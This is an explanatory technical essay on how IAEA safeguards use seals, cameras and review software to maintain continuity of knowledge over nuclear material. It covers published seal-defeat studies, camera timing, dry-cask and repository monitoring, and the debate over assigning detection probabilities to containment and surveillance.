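Inspectors can't reach some surfaces, such as the underside of a heavy cask. An immobilization seal ties the cask to something fixed, so inspectors can rely on evidence that the cask hasn't moved. This works only if someone examined the underside before the cask was put in place, the anchor is really fixed, and nobody can reach the underside from below. The lid still needs its own seal. The seal also restricts the operator, because moving the cask for any reason, including maintenance, ends the continuity of knowledge for the hidden surface.

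An EOSS loop can be more than 1,000 m long, so a single seal could in principle secure a whole row of casks. That would reduce the number of seals needed, but opening the loop once would cast doubt on every cask in the row.

### What happened when Los Alamos tested seals

The best-known independent tests of seals come from Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The team counts a seal as defeated if someone can open it, then close it again or replace it with a counterfeit, without being detected.

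An early study, *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, covered 79 designs, some of them in use or under consideration for nuclear safeguards and weapons control. The researchers defeated all of them with quick, low-tech methods. A seal's price was a poor guide to its security, and the researchers thought cheap modifications would greatly improve many of the designs.

The numbers grew as the work went on. Johnston and Garcia's *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, a paper for a 2001 US Army statistics conference, reports 289 defeats on 198 designs. Argonne National Laboratory's later *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals* covers 244 designs, from simple mechanical seals to advanced electronic ones. The three figures look like running totals, so they shouldn't be added together.

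"Defeated" covers a wide range, because whether a tampered seal passes depends on how hard the examiner looks. Johnston and Garcia therefore grade each defeat by the most thorough examination that it would survive:

- the usual inspection procedure;
- an unusually careful look at the outside;
- a careful look at the inside and outside after opening the seal;
- the best forensic analysis available.

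They put about 15% of the 289 defeats, or roughly 43, in the last group because they could think of no method that would reveal them. Even if each was on a different design, they would affect at most 22% of the 198 designs. For the rest, the team knew of no defeat that would escape every kind of examination. This is more encouraging than the result for the 79 passive seals, but it covers only the attacks the team had thought of. As Johnston and Garcia point out, a vulnerability assessment has no clear end point, and an adversary may be the first to find the best attack.

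### How far the results apply to IAEA seals

About 19% of the 244 designs, or some 46, had a role in nuclear safeguards, so the study covered more than cheap tags for cargo and electricity meters. But Americans also use "safeguards" for the protection of material inside their own plants, so the 46 are not necessarily IAEA seals. The published totals don't give a separate result for these 46.

IAEA procedures are also stricter than many. Examiners in Vienna take a metal seal apart and compare its inside with an image, which is close to the third examination on the Los Alamos scale. This should catch a defeat that would fool only a guard glancing at the outside. Johnston and Garcia say a seal is no better than the procedures for buying, storing, installing and inspecting it, which they often found vague or inconsistent. The IAEA has standard procedures and a database of its seals, which should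 rule out some of the easier defeats.

Other differences favor the diverter. The Argonne times for defeating seals are for one practiced person working alone with low-tech methods. A government that wanted to divert plutonium could assign a laboratory to the problem. It would also have IAEA seals on its territory for years at a time, with plenty of opportunity to study them.

The switch to checking seals on site could make the checks more or less reliable. Johnston and Garcia observe that beating a seal, unlike beating a lock, is mostly a matter of fooling people rather than hardware. Software that compares photographs isn't affected by fatigue or time pressure. But a laboratory can't examine the inside of a seal that stays on its container. The agency could get some of both benefits by still sending a random share of the new seals to Vienna.

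When Los Alamos National Laboratory publicized the early findings, it stressed that defeating one seal doesn't mean a whole security program has failed. That is a fair point about a store with cameras, guards and some re-measurement, but it is less reassuring for a sealed cask that nobody will ever measure again.

### The IAEA's own testing and redesign

The IAEA has paid attention to the problem and asked the Los Alamos team to consult. It also has an independent body assess every sealing system it authorizes, so that it can deal with weaknesses, because "so much reliance is placed on sealing systems". The IAEA describes this policy but doesn't report what the assessors found.

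It is important that assessors are independent, because Johnston and Garcia often saw manufacturers and vendors test their own products and find few problems. They consider an assessment that finds no vulnerabilities worthless, since every device has some. They also recommend publishing a summary without the sensitive details, so that outsiders can judge how thorough the work was. Without such a summary, a reader can know that the IAEA's seals were assessed but not how they performed.

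Several design changes address known weak points. The metal seal cannot monitor its wire, and in 2011 the agency expected to have an electrical probe for checking the wire in the field by the following year. It also planned to read each seal's surface with a laser, which it expected to produce fewer errors than comparing images. IAEA's *Safeguarding the Future* describes a search for better passive loop seals, a type that now includes the field verifiable seal. A newer version of COBRA has reflective particles in its body as a second random pattern.

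Electronic seals have gone through three generations. German researchers began developing the first in the late 1970s. EOSS replaced it, and the asymmetric seal is now replacing EOSS. Regular replacement makes sense if adversaries learn over time. If they do, keeping one type of metal seal in service for more than half a century, even with improvements, seems to have given them a long time to learn how to defeat it.

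Abbas and Peerani add that the inspectorates never rely on a single containment measure and combine at least two technologies with surveillance and other checks. A state that has to defeat two unrelated devices is less likely to succeed than the Los Alamos results for single seals suggest.

### Estimating the silent-failure rate

A silent failure occurs when someone has gained access but the seal still passes inspection. For this to happen, the state must have a technique that works on that type of seal, and the examiners must miss any traces it leaves. If the probability that the state has such a technique is a, and the probability that the examiners miss the traces, given that it does, is m, then the probability of a silent failure is a × m. This assumes that a state without such a technique would leave obvious damage.

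The Los Alamos work is evidence about a. One small team defeated all 79 passive designs in its early study, so it would be rash to assume that a determined government couldn't defeat a given seal. Strong design and secrecy may lower a for IAEA seals, but nothing published shows by how much. The cautious choice is to set a close to 1, in which case the result depends almost entirely on m.

There is almost no public evidence about m. The IAEA reports that its surveillance systems, measuring systems and electronic seals exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025, but it calculates that figure from the number of system failures, so it shows only that the equipment very rarely broke down. A seal that someone had opened without leaving a trace would still count as available.

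The yearly totals of verified seals don't help measure m either. If 24,000 seals pass inspection, perhaps nobody tampered with any of them, or perhaps a few people tampered skillfully enough to escape detection. To measure m, the agency would have to have testers tamper with some seals, mix them with good ones, and give them to examiners without warning.

Measuring how often examiners miss tampering takes a modest number of seals. If examiners caught all of 29 tampered seals, that would show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 10% of seals opened in that way, because examiners with a 10% miss rate would catch all 29 less than 5% of the time. Showing a miss rate below 1% at the same confidence would take 299 seals with no misses.

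Johnston and Garcia found that sponsors are rarely willing to pay for thorough blind tests. Most are content to hear about an attack or watch a demonstration. When tests do happen, managers often send their best inspectors, who know they are being tested and look harder than usual, so the results are probably too favorable.

Even a well-run test would apply only to the techniques the testers used. A state that used a different technique might get past examiners who had caught all 299 in the test.

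Examiners could also reduce m by being more suspicious, but this would cause more false alarms. Johnston and Garcia say that false alarms are usually about as unwelcome as misses, but may be acceptable when there is a reliable way to follow them up. In the store of 500 containers, inspectors can follow up by opening a suspect container and measuring it, so they can treat doubtful seals as broken. For a welded cask of spent fuel, a false alarm could mean months of work, and examiners will be under pressure to treat doubtful seals as intact.

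The public evidence therefore gives good reason to believe that the silent-failure rate of IAEA seals is above zero, but it doesn't show whether the rate is 2% or 20%. Inspectors who set P_CS at 0.9 because of their seals are making a judgment that no published test confirms.

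## How cameras cover the time between inspections

A metal seal can show that someone opened a container. A camera can also show when people entered the store, what they moved and in which direction. A diverter has to use different methods to defeat a camera than to defeat a seal. The IAEA relies on cameras because keeping an inspector in every store around the clock would cost far too much. It had 1,133 cameras in 2009 and nearly 1,400 in 2025, according to Xinhua's report for that year.

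Cameras work best where little happens. In a spent fuel pond or the store of 500 containers, any large moving object is unusual, but in a busy workshop inspectors would have to pick out a theft from hundreds of ordinary movements. A typical installation has two or more cameras that together see the whole area. Items have to look large enough in the picture to identify. A forklift carrying a drum would be easy to recognize, but a picture of a worker leaving with a bag might not show whether it held 2 kg of plutonium. Inspectors would therefore have to treat any unexplained visit to the containers as a possible theft.

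### From the lens to a signed picture

When a camera in the store takes a picture, its core module turns the image into data, compresses it, adds the time and signs the result with a private key. The newest electronic seals sign their data in the same way. If anyone changes even one pixel, the signature check fails. A trustworthy time stamp also stops someone from passing off yesterday's picture as today's.

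The module sits in a tamper-indicating housing with its own electronic seal, because anyone who could reach the image before the camera signed it could replace it unnoticed. Richter points out that after signing, the cables, computers and communication links that carry the image can be commercial products, and outside contractors can repair them, since tampering there would be detectable. The camera keeps a copy on its own memory card and, where the state allows it, sends an encrypted copy to Vienna through an on-site recorder.

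A signature authenticates the file but cannot show that the scene was real. If someone put a photograph of the untouched store in front of the lens, the camera would sign a picture of the photograph. In 2011, the IAEA was developing a laser rangefinder to counter this trick by measuring distance, since a photograph would be much closer to the camera than the far wall of the store.

### How often to take a picture

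The IAEA sets the interval between pictures so that a moving item will appear in at least two of them. One picture of a drum on a forklift shows that the drum was being moved, but inspectors need a second picture to tell whether it was leaving or arriving.

If a removal is visible for D minutes and the camera takes a picture every T minutes, at least D/T pictures (rounded down to a whole number) will show it. To guarantee two pictures, T can't be more than half of D, so a removal visible for 30 minutes requires a picture at least every 15 minutes.

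| Time between pictures | Pictures of a 30-minute removal | Chance of at least one if the removal starts at a random time | Chance of at least one if the diverter knows the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | At least 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 minutes | At least 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 minutes | 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 45 minutes | 0 or 1 | 67% | 0% |
| Random, averaging 45 minutes | Varies | 49% | 49% |

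If a camera takes a picture every 45 minutes and removing a container takes 30 minutes, a diverter who doesn't know the schedule has a one-in-three chance of avoiding the camera. The chance of avoiding it in four removals at random times is only about 1%. But a diverter who knows the schedule can start each removal just after one picture and finish 15 minutes before the next. Inspectors should plan for this, since staff who work near a camera for years may well learn its timing.

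Random timing offers some protection. According to Richter, early models of the IAEA's Minolta film camera could take pictures at constant or random intervals. If a camera took pictures completely at random, averaging one every 45 minutes, a diverter making four removals would have about a 93% chance of appearing in at least one picture, even if they knew the average.

A short fixed interval is better still, but it was hard to achieve with film. Later Minolta cameras held 7,200 frames, enough for only 50 days at one frame every 10 minutes. To cover a 90-day absence, an inspector would have had to set the interval to 18 minutes. A recent camera described by Abbas and Peerani stores more than a million color images on its memory card, enough for 19 years at 10-minute intervals.

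The interval should be well below the limit, for two reasons. First, a practiced team might work faster than the plant's staff normally do. If it could remove a container in 12 minutes, a 10-minute interval would guarantee at least one picture of the removal, but a 15-minute interval could miss it. Second, pictures sometimes go missing. If one is lost, a 10-minute interval leaves a 20-minute gap, which is too short for a 30-minute removal, while a 20-minute interval leaves a 40-minute gap, which is long enough.

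These calculations also depend on how long the evidence stays in view, which may be longer or shorter than the removal itself. If a thief takes a drum and leaves an empty space, every later picture will show the gap, so one picture a day would be enough. But if the thief puts a dummy drum in its place, the gap is filled within minutes. The IAEA lists dummies and material borrowed from other facilities among the ways a state might conceal a diversion, so the pictures have to be frequent enough to catch the swap.

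A thief who opens a drum where it stands may be visible for only a few minutes. A camera that takes pictures 10 minutes apart could miss this, leaving inspectors to rely on the seal. Any traces of tampering remain on a seal until someone examines or replaces it, so inspectors can use seals to detect brief events that cameras miss.

A camera can also take extra pictures when something in the scene changes, or when a radiation detector or electronic seal sends a signal. Abbas and Peerani say that inspectors use a fixed interval in almost all cases, because motion triggers need a lot of experience and testing to avoid missing scenes. Regular pictures also show that the camera was working. If a camera with only a motion trigger recorded nothing all week, inspectors couldn't tell from its pictures whether the store had been quiet or the trigger had failed.

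### What happens when equipment fails

Some faults only delay the inspectors' access to the pictures, while others leave a period with no usable pictures at all.

| Fault | Protection | Effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| The link to Vienna fails | Copies at the site | Delayed |
| The recorder at the site fails | Copy on the camera's memory card | Delayed |
| The mains power fails | Batteries | Complete until the batteries run out |
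| The lights fail | Battery-powered lamp | Lost if the lamp fails too, because the pictures show nothing |
| The camera stops working | Second camera covering the same area | Lost if there is no second camera |
| Someone destroys the camera and its card | Copies already sent elsewhere | Earlier pictures survive |

Local storage and remote transmission protect against different faults. Local storage keeps the pictures when a broken cable interrupts transmission. Transmission guards against someone smashing the camera, which could otherwise destroy months of evidence. Inspectors would easily notice the damage, but without transmitted pictures they would no longer know what had happened before the attack.

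The recent single-camera unit that Abbas and Peerani describe can take more than 50,000 pictures on battery power, enough for over three months at one picture every three minutes, or just over a month at one a minute. An older server that collected pictures from several cameras could run for only about 48 hours without mains power. After that, inspectors would depend on the cameras' own batteries and memory cards.

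State-of-health data include battery charge, temperature, free storage and signs of tampering. By 2011, the IAEA collected these data every night from remotely connected systems. Technicians normally reviewed them daily, though a review could take up to three working days.

Remote data on a camera's condition can shorten the gap in its pictures after a failure, though they can't recover the pictures it missed. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days and a camera fails at a random time between visits. Without remote data, it will be out of action for an average of 45 days. If a nightly report shows the fault and a technician arrives within a week of the report being reviewed, the gap should be less than two weeks. That is still far longer than the 30 minutes a thief needs. Warnings before a failure, such as a report of a weakening battery, are more valuable because a technician may be able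 to prevent the gap.

The same data could help a diverter, because cutting the mains power will stop a camera whose backup battery is dead. The IAEA therefore wants such reports to stay confidential until someone has fixed the fault.

The IAEA has used remote transmission routinely since 1997. By 2010, it had connected 140 of about 400 camera systems and 93 radiation monitoring systems, and it thought the total might double within five years. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the agency had recently approved routine remote transmission at reactors in the United Arab Emirates. It also credits remote data collection and surveillance with helping maintain continuity of knowledge in Ukraine, where inspectors have had difficulty reaching some facilities.

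Remote transmission should allow fewer and shorter visits, but the IAEA said in 2011 that the saving was difficult to calculate accurately because remote monitoring had become part of many larger inspection plans. The state also has to agree to remote transmission. Richter notes that operators may worry that an intruder might exploit the IAEA's remote access to equipment inside their plants.

### Reviewing the pictures

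Inspectors learn nothing from even a perfect recording until someone reviews it. Richter recalls that in the early days some inspectors developed the film in their hotel bathtubs and then reviewed it on simple viewers. Video did not need developing, but it produced far more pictures to review.

Abbas and Peerani say that Euratom, the European Commission's nuclear inspectorate, has to review about half a million images a day, which nobody could do manually. At one image a second, reviewing a day's images would take 139 hours, which is more than 17 people could do in an eight-hour day. The European Union has just over 600 safeguards cameras. If all the images come from them, each camera takes a picture about every two minutes. An interval of 10 minutes would reduce the total to about 86,000 a day, but it would also give a fast-moving thief more time between pictures.

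Review software first helps inspectors check the signatures and look for missing pictures, then compares pictures to find changes in the scene. Richter reports that recording only when the scene changes can produce up to 20 times fewer images than recording at a constant interval. If the review software could achieve the same reduction, Euratom's half million images would fall to 25,000, which one person could check in about seven hours at one a second. The reduction would be smaller in a busy area. An early film scanner from about 1981 copied every changed scene to a video disc, and in busy areas the disc often filled up and stopped the review.

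A camera that records only changes permanently loses any evidence that a badly adjusted trigger misses. If the camera records everything and review software filters the pictures later, inspectors can go back to the full recording when they suspect that the software missed something.

The newest software uses deep learning, a form of machine learning, and learns from many example images. By mid-2025, the IAEA had authorized it for reviewing images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The agency reports that the software substantially reduces the time inspectors spend on review. It did not give rates of missed events or false alarms when it announced the authorizations, so it is impossible to tell whether the faster review makes detection less reliable.

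Software that recognizes objects could ignore a moving shadow that would set off a scene-change detector, but if it were trained only to recognize drums, it could also miss a drum hidden in a crate. With support from the European Commission, the IAEA plans to add a second object-detection method to its review software, and this second method might catch some of the first one's mistakes. Scene-change detection is still a useful check because it doesn't depend on recognizing what moved.

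Inspectors could measure the miss rate by staging removals in front of the cameras and mixing those pictures with ordinary ones. As with tampered seals, they would need 299 staged removals without a miss to show a rate below 1%. They could repeat the test on the same recordings every time the software changed, which they could not do when testing human examiners.

The miss rate affects how many containers inspectors have to re-measure. A 10-minute interval guarantees pictures of a 30-minute removal, but if the reviewers recognize only 85% of such removals, the chance that the cameras reveal the theft (P_CS) is 0.85. To reach a total detection probability of 90%, inspectors relying on cameras alone would have to re-measure 49 of the 500 containers. Shortening the interval to one minute might give reviewers a clearer sequence, but it wouldn't help if the software had discarded the whole event.

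The wait between reviews also uses up part of the one-month detection goal for highly enriched uranium. In 2011, the IAEA said reviews of verification data, including camera images, were weeks apart. If inspectors review the images every three weeks, they may have only a week left to investigate a removal that happened just after the last review.

### Matching pictures with declared movements

Inspectors compare the recordings with the operator's declarations. A forklift leaving with a drum is an anomaly only if nobody declared the movement. A declared movement that doesn't appear in the recordings is also an anomaly.

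An operator could still hide a theft behind a legitimate job. Suppose it declares that workers will take one drum to a laboratory on Tuesday morning, and they take two. The pictures will match the declaration in time and place, so a reviewer also has to count the drums. Inspectors who later counted the containers would notice the missing drum, unless the workers had replaced it with a dummy.

Doing the matching quickly can be important before a step that is hard to reverse, such as welding a canister of spent fuel shut. The IAEA describes a "near real time system" that compares declared events with those its equipment recorded and notifies the operator when the two agree, so that the operator can go ahead. If a discrepancy appeared before the welding, inspectors could still measure the fuel. The agency and the European Commission have built a first prototype for the spent fuel repository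 in Finland.

### Cameras shared with the state

The IAEA sometimes shares equipment with a state, a regional inspectorate such as Euratom or a plant operator. This avoids installing two sets of cameras in the same room. The IAEA reported in 2025 that state and regional authorities have also provided cameras for joint use and helped to develop review software.

An inspectorate that uses a camera supplied by the party it is inspecting needs a reason to trust the pictures. Public-key signatures provide part of that reason. Both sides can check a signature, but neither can forge one without the private key inside the camera. That key must never have left the camera, because a state with a copy could sign false pictures that would pass every check. The IAEA therefore has to control how the keys are created or be able to verify the process.

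Current cameras keep all the sensitive parts in a sealed core module, so other parties can install and replace the remaining parts without affecting the authenticity of the data. The IAEA authorizes equipment for particular kinds of joint use and draws up a written arrangement covering the procedures and any extra measures needed to keep its conclusions independent.

Sharing the pictures would show a diverter where the cameras have blind spots, and the time stamps would reveal the schedule. The IAEA generally doesn't give states detailed information from its equipment, but the head of its safeguards department can approve exceptions case by case. Under an automated system introduced in 2009, the state or operator first submits an encrypted declaration, and the IAEA's server releases the relevant data only after checking it. This makes it harder for a state to adjust its declaration to fit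 what the cameras recorded, unless the state already receives its own copy of the data directly from a shared camera.

Shared review software is harder to protect than shared pictures. Even if every signature is valid, the software could leave certain pictures off the list it shows the inspector. The IAEA could test for this by having its own staff review a random sample of the pictures the software left out.

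## How the IAEA turns seal and camera results into a re-measurement requirement

Inspectors who return to the store of 500 containers judge whether the seals and cameras worked, and a set of rules then determines whether they may keep relying on the earlier measurements. They don't calculate P_CS, the chance that containment and surveillance (C/S) would have revealed a theft.

For individual facilities, the rules come from the Safeguards Criteria, which the IAEA introduced in 1991. Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, recalls that the agency wanted its inspectors to work consistently around the world and took three years to write the Criteria. Inspectors used the Criteria to plan their work, and the agency used them afterwards to judge whether that work had been sufficient. Larrimore reported good early experience with dual C/S (two measures on the same items) in 1993,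 and the IAEA had refined its rules for dual C/S by 1996. Larrimore helped write the Criteria, so this is a sympathetic account.

The Criteria specify how often and how thoroughly inspectors should check each type of facility. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) gives three time limits for detecting the abrupt loss of one significant quantity (SQ). Inspectors have one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same material in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that would need more processing, such as low-enriched uranium.

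The Criteria also use the three verification levels of 20%, 50% and 90%. The choice depends on the type of material and the purpose of the inspection, such as checking a full inventory or a transfer. The IAEA lists these levels without saying which one applies to items whose seals are in order. The 50% and 25% in the Russian guide are one national regulator's advice to its own plants, so they don't establish which level applies in international inspections.

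### How inspectors grade the evidence

The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary classes a seal check as a yes-or-no test of whether the seal shows evidence of tampering. In practice, inspectors may also be unable to tell, because a camera lost power or a seal corroded.

Haddal and colleagues describe how IAEA policy deals with this. If inspectors can evaluate the C/S measures as successful, they have maintained continuity of knowledge. If they can't, they have lost it and must verify the material again. Missing evidence therefore has the same consequence for measurement as evidence of access, although a cut wire will probably lead to harder questions for the operator. Applied to the three possibilities, the policy works like this:

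| What the devices show | Continuity of knowledge | Under single C/S | Under dual C/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| They worked throughout and show no access | Maintained | Re-measurement may be unnecessary | No re-measurement required |
| Too little to tell | Lost | Verify again | Verify again |
| Access | Lost | Verify again | Verify again |

The table treats the two measures in dual C/S as one system, but one can fail while the other keeps working. Suppose the seals on a group of containers are intact but the camera didn't work for a month. Inspectors should measure again on a strict reading, because only one of the two required measures worked. A more lenient reading would let them treat the containers as if they had been under single C/S. Re-measuring would take some days in the store but could take months for a welded cask of spent fuel, so there would be much more pressure to be lenient with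 the cask.

How much inspectors must re-measure depends on what the failed seal or camera covered. A broken seal casts doubt on one container. If a camera was the store's only protection and it failed, all 500 containers are in doubt, and inspectors working at the high level would again have to measure 219 of them.

Haddal and colleagues' case study of plutonium waste shows why the IAEA normally applies dual C/S to material that is hard to measure again. They think dual C/S is unlikely to be necessary while the drums of waste are being trucked from South Carolina to New Mexico. If a seal looked doubtful on arrival, the site could set the drums aside, under seal or camera, until inspectors had measured them. Once the drums are underground, nobody can measure them, so the IAEA's policy calls for dual C/S.

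### What changed under State-level approaches

Critics of the Criteria called them inflexible and too prescriptive. According to Larrimore, states with large nuclear programs also felt that the IAEA was inspecting them too much. Under the Criteria, the IAEA assumed that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a weapon, so it would treat two identical stores in different countries much the same.

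In 2001, the IAEA began developing a separate safeguards approach for each state, starting with those in which it had the most confidence. For a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, the agency now analyzes the steps the state would have to take to get material for a weapon. A state that wanted to use its spent fuel would have to remove some assemblies, separate out the plutonium and convert it to metal. Inspectors can try to detect any of these steps, and the IAEA decides how much effort to give each one based partly on what the state is technically able to do.

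This lets the IAEA vary how often inspectors visit and how much they do on each visit. It had such approaches for 53 states in 2014. By the end of 2019 it had them for 131 states, which held 97% of the safeguarded material in countries with comprehensive agreements, according to the IAEA (2020).

The Criteria are still in use. In 2014 the IAEA said that they would remain the primary basis for its work at declared facilities in the many states for which it had not drawn its "broader conclusion", a finding that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Larrimore notes that the Criteria also apply in states with an older type of agreement that covers only specified items.

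The IAEA says it will follow up anomalies such as broken seals in every state, but state-level approaches can affect how soon an inspector sees a broken seal and how much measurement follows. If the agency lowered the verification level for the store from 90% to 50%, for example, inspectors who lost continuity for all 500 containers would measure 80 of them instead of 219.

Outsiders cannot easily check how the IAEA uses this freedom. The Washington think tank FDD (2017) pointed out that the agency's guidelines still set minimum quantity and timeliness goals for each facility, but that its annual safeguards report no longer shows whether inspectors met them.

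### Spent fuel in dry casks

Dry casks are the clearest case of containment and surveillance (C/S) replacing re-measurement. After spent fuel has cooled in a pool for several years, operators can move it into a metal canister inside a thick metal or concrete shell. In a study of very long-term storage, Argonne National Laboratory counted more than ten types of cask. Older casks hold as few as four assemblies from a pressurized water reactor, and newer casks hold up to 33.

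If each assembly contains 9 kg of plutonium, like those in the fuel pond described earlier, a cask of 33 holds about 300 kg, or 37 SQs. A diverter would need to take only one assembly from one cask, so inspectors would have to open 90 out of every 100 casks for a 90% chance of selecting the one with the missing assembly. Even a 20% chance would mean opening 20. The detection goal for plutonium in spent fuel is three months, so in principle they would have to do this four times a year, moving highly radioactive fuel behind heavy shielding each time, which no inspectorate could manage.

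#### Before the lid closes

The last measurement therefore takes place before or during loading, and it has to be good enough to rely on for decades. Haddal and colleagues explain that the type of measurement required depends on how the fuel is built. If nobody could dismantle an assembly without leaving obvious signs, as with welded assemblies, the IAEA requires only a test for gross defects, in which all or most of the material is missing. If someone could take the assembly apart and reassemble it unnoticed, inspectors have to look for partial or bias defects, such as a few missing pins.

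For the second case, the IAEA can use the gamma-ray scanner from the pond example. It is a watertight ring that surrounds the fuel, so it works for an assembly in a pool but not for a loaded cask several meters tall.

Nobody can seal an open cask, so cameras have to follow the fuel from the measurement until the lid is closed. Richter describes an arrangement in which the operator's staff seal the cask in view of a camera. The electronic seal is linked to the camera, so the system can record pictures when someone attaches or detaches the seal. This saves an inspector's visit and still gives the agency evidence of the same event from both the seal and the camera.

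If dual C/S then remains successful, inspectors don't have to measure the fuel again. Haddal and colleagues give the example of fuel verified at a reactor and later sent to an encapsulation plant, where operators package it for burial. The fuel would not need a new measurement on arrival, even after many years in storage. If inspectors had used the gamma-ray scanner, they would be relying on seven minutes of measurement per assembly for the whole period.

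#### Reaching the seals

Checking the seals on a cask can be difficult. Aymanns, Rezniczek and colleagues (2017), in *Sealing Systems in German Spent Fuel Storage Facilities*, expected Germany to have more than 1,000 casks in storage once operators had emptied its reactors, with all the fuel in casks by the end of 2027. The casks are about 6 m high, and the seals are on top. Replacing a seal takes longer than checking it in place or reading it remotely, and exposes the inspector and storage staff to more radiation.

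Checking one seal on each of 1,000 casks every three months would require 4,000 checks a year, a sixth of the number of seals the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. Checking a random sample would save little work, because a diverter needs to open only one cask.

Remote reading avoids most of this work. Finch, Chernikova and colleagues report in *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal* that operators can connect up to 32 electronic seals in a chain and read them all through one connection. A hall with 80 casks would need three chains. Someone would still have to climb up to replace batteries or a failed seal, and to check that the lid and the seal's attachment were sound.

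#### Storage for fifty years or more

Argonne National Laboratory warned that spent fuel could stay in storage for more than 50 or even 100 years, and that a site meant to hold it for 20 years could end up holding it for 50 because no repository was ready. According to the IAEA's figures for 2011, reactor cores and spent fuel contained 136,744 significant quantities (SQs) of plutonium, or about 1,100 tonnes. That was more than three quarters of all the material under safeguards, measured in SQs.

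No seal or camera in use today is likely to last that long, so the laboratory recommended planning to update or replace C/S equipment periodically. Each replacement risks losing continuity, because the new device has to be working before the old one is removed. An electronic seal whose batteries last two years would need about 25 changes in 50 years. If each change had a 1% chance of leaving a gap (an invented rate), each cask would have a 22% chance of at least one gap. External power or a longer-lived passive seal would reduce the number of changes.

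A gap like this is an administrative failure and doesn't mean anyone has touched the fuel. But under the IAEA's rule, inspectors who can't evaluate C/S as successful have to verify the fuel again, so they need a way to do that with the cask closed.

#### Measuring through the wall

Inspectors have no good way to measure the contents of a dry cask without opening it, because the shell that protects people from the radiation also hides the radiation that an instrument would measure. *Nu Tools* (Akindele, Bowden and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Department of Energy that drew on interviews with 41 experts, listed this kind of measurement as a capability that was still needed.

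They thought neutrino detectors might eventually provide it. Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost anything, so no cask can block them, but this also makes them very hard to detect. The study found that current detectors were generally not as mature as inspectors would need.

A more modest option is to record a "fingerprint" of each cask, such as the pattern of radiation outside it, and compare it with a later one. Argonne National Laboratory recommended developing fingerprints that would remain usable over long periods. This is difficult because the radiation weakens as the fuel ages, so inspectors would have to distinguish normal decay from a missing assembly. Decay doesn't affect the laser maps that the IAEA used on casks in Canada in 2024, but those maps show only whether someone has cut into the surface. Both methods add evidence that the earlier plutonium measurement is still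 valid, but neither measures the plutonium again.

### Final disposal

Once the fuel is buried, inspectors lose even the expensive option of opening a cask. Finch and colleagues call the resulting reliance on C/S "unprecedented". Inspectors last see the fuel at the encapsulation plant. After that, they can't verify it again if C/S fails, although the rule requires them to.

Transport to the repository is a weak point. Finch and colleagues suggest that each transport cask may need two independent seals, whereas Haddal and colleagues think dual C/S is probably unnecessary for waste drums in transit. The two views are consistent because inspectors could measure a suspect drum on arrival but could hardly re-measure fuel inside a disposal canister.

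In an underground repository, the containment is the rock itself, which has no clear edge for inspectors to examine. The IAEA therefore has the state declare a zone around the repository where nobody may dig. Inspectors then watch the tunnels and look for undeclared excavation. Finch and colleagues recommend several independent measures at every entrance, because no single one would be conclusive. For example, someone might hide a canister among excavated rock, and old fuel emits less radiation, which makes it harder to detect.

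Inspectors would also like to confirm that the canister going underground is the one that left the encapsulation plant. Engraving a number on it could start corrosion, and the canister has to last for a very long time. Weight and heat do little to distinguish canisters, because operators try to load them all in much the same way. Finch and colleagues describe a method that uses ultrasound to read grooves on the inside of the lid. They expect it to take about five minutes per canister, but it had been demonstrated only in a laboratory. Even a perfect identification method would only show which canister it was, so inspectors would still depend on C/S for evidence about the contents.

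### The dispute over numbers

Inspectors who have only C/S would benefit from knowing how likely it is to reveal a theft. Richter holds that nobody can determine this without quantitative measurements.

The case for this view is strong. In safeguards, a detection probability is the chance of detecting the loss of a stated amount of material, and a seal doesn't measure amounts. Even if inspectors knew the results of past attacks, those results might be a poor guide to the next one, because a government would choose the method most likely to work. A published figure of, say, 93% would look more scientific than it was, and a budget office might use it to justify fewer inspections.

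Richter adds that a detection probability can become nearly meaningless even when inspectors measure everything. In a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects the error in a full plutonium balance to have a standard deviation of about 1% of the amount handled. For a plant handling 8,000 kg a year, that is 80 kg, or ten SQs. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the loss of one SQ about 6% of the time, barely more often than it would raise an alarm with nothing missing. Richter concludes that C/S and inspection become more important in such plants.

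Others do put numbers on C/S, including Bean and Tyree in their model for Yucca Mountain and, implicitly, the Russian guide. The IAEA's 2001 glossary offers some support for this. It treats a seal check as a statistical test, and gives "non-detection probability" as the common term for the chance of wrongly passing a test. If examiners can pass a tampered seal by mistake, that mistake has some probability, even if no one has measured it.

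Richter's distinction still matters for a container that people open regularly, because the probability of detecting an opened seal is not the probability of detecting a loss of 8 kg. It matters much less for a cask, because nobody can remove an assembly without opening the cask or breaking through it. The probability of detecting access to a cask is therefore a reasonable substitute for the probability of detecting theft, provided that inspectors follow up every alarm.

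The best argument for modeling is that the rules already contain an assumption about P_CS. When inspectors reduce or skip re-measurement because C/S was successful, they keep the original detection probability only if P_CS is high enough to make up the difference. The formula for combining C/S with measurement gives the minimum in each case:

| Verification level without C/S | Level after successful C/S | Minimum P_CS |
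|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.875 |
| 0.9 | No re-measurement | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | No re-measurement | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | No re-measurement | 0.2 |

A successful C/S result removes the need for re-measurement at both the 20% and 90% levels. Skipping a measurement at the 20% level requires assuming very little about the seals, but at the 90% level it requires assuming that C/S would reveal nine thefts out of ten, which no public test of IAEA seals has shown.

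Using two containment and surveillance measures together (dual C/S) makes the bolder assumption easier to accept. If the two fail independently, each has to detect only 68% of thefts for the pair to detect 90%. But if there is a 10% chance that one insider could defeat both, the pair can't detect more than 90%, however good the devices are.

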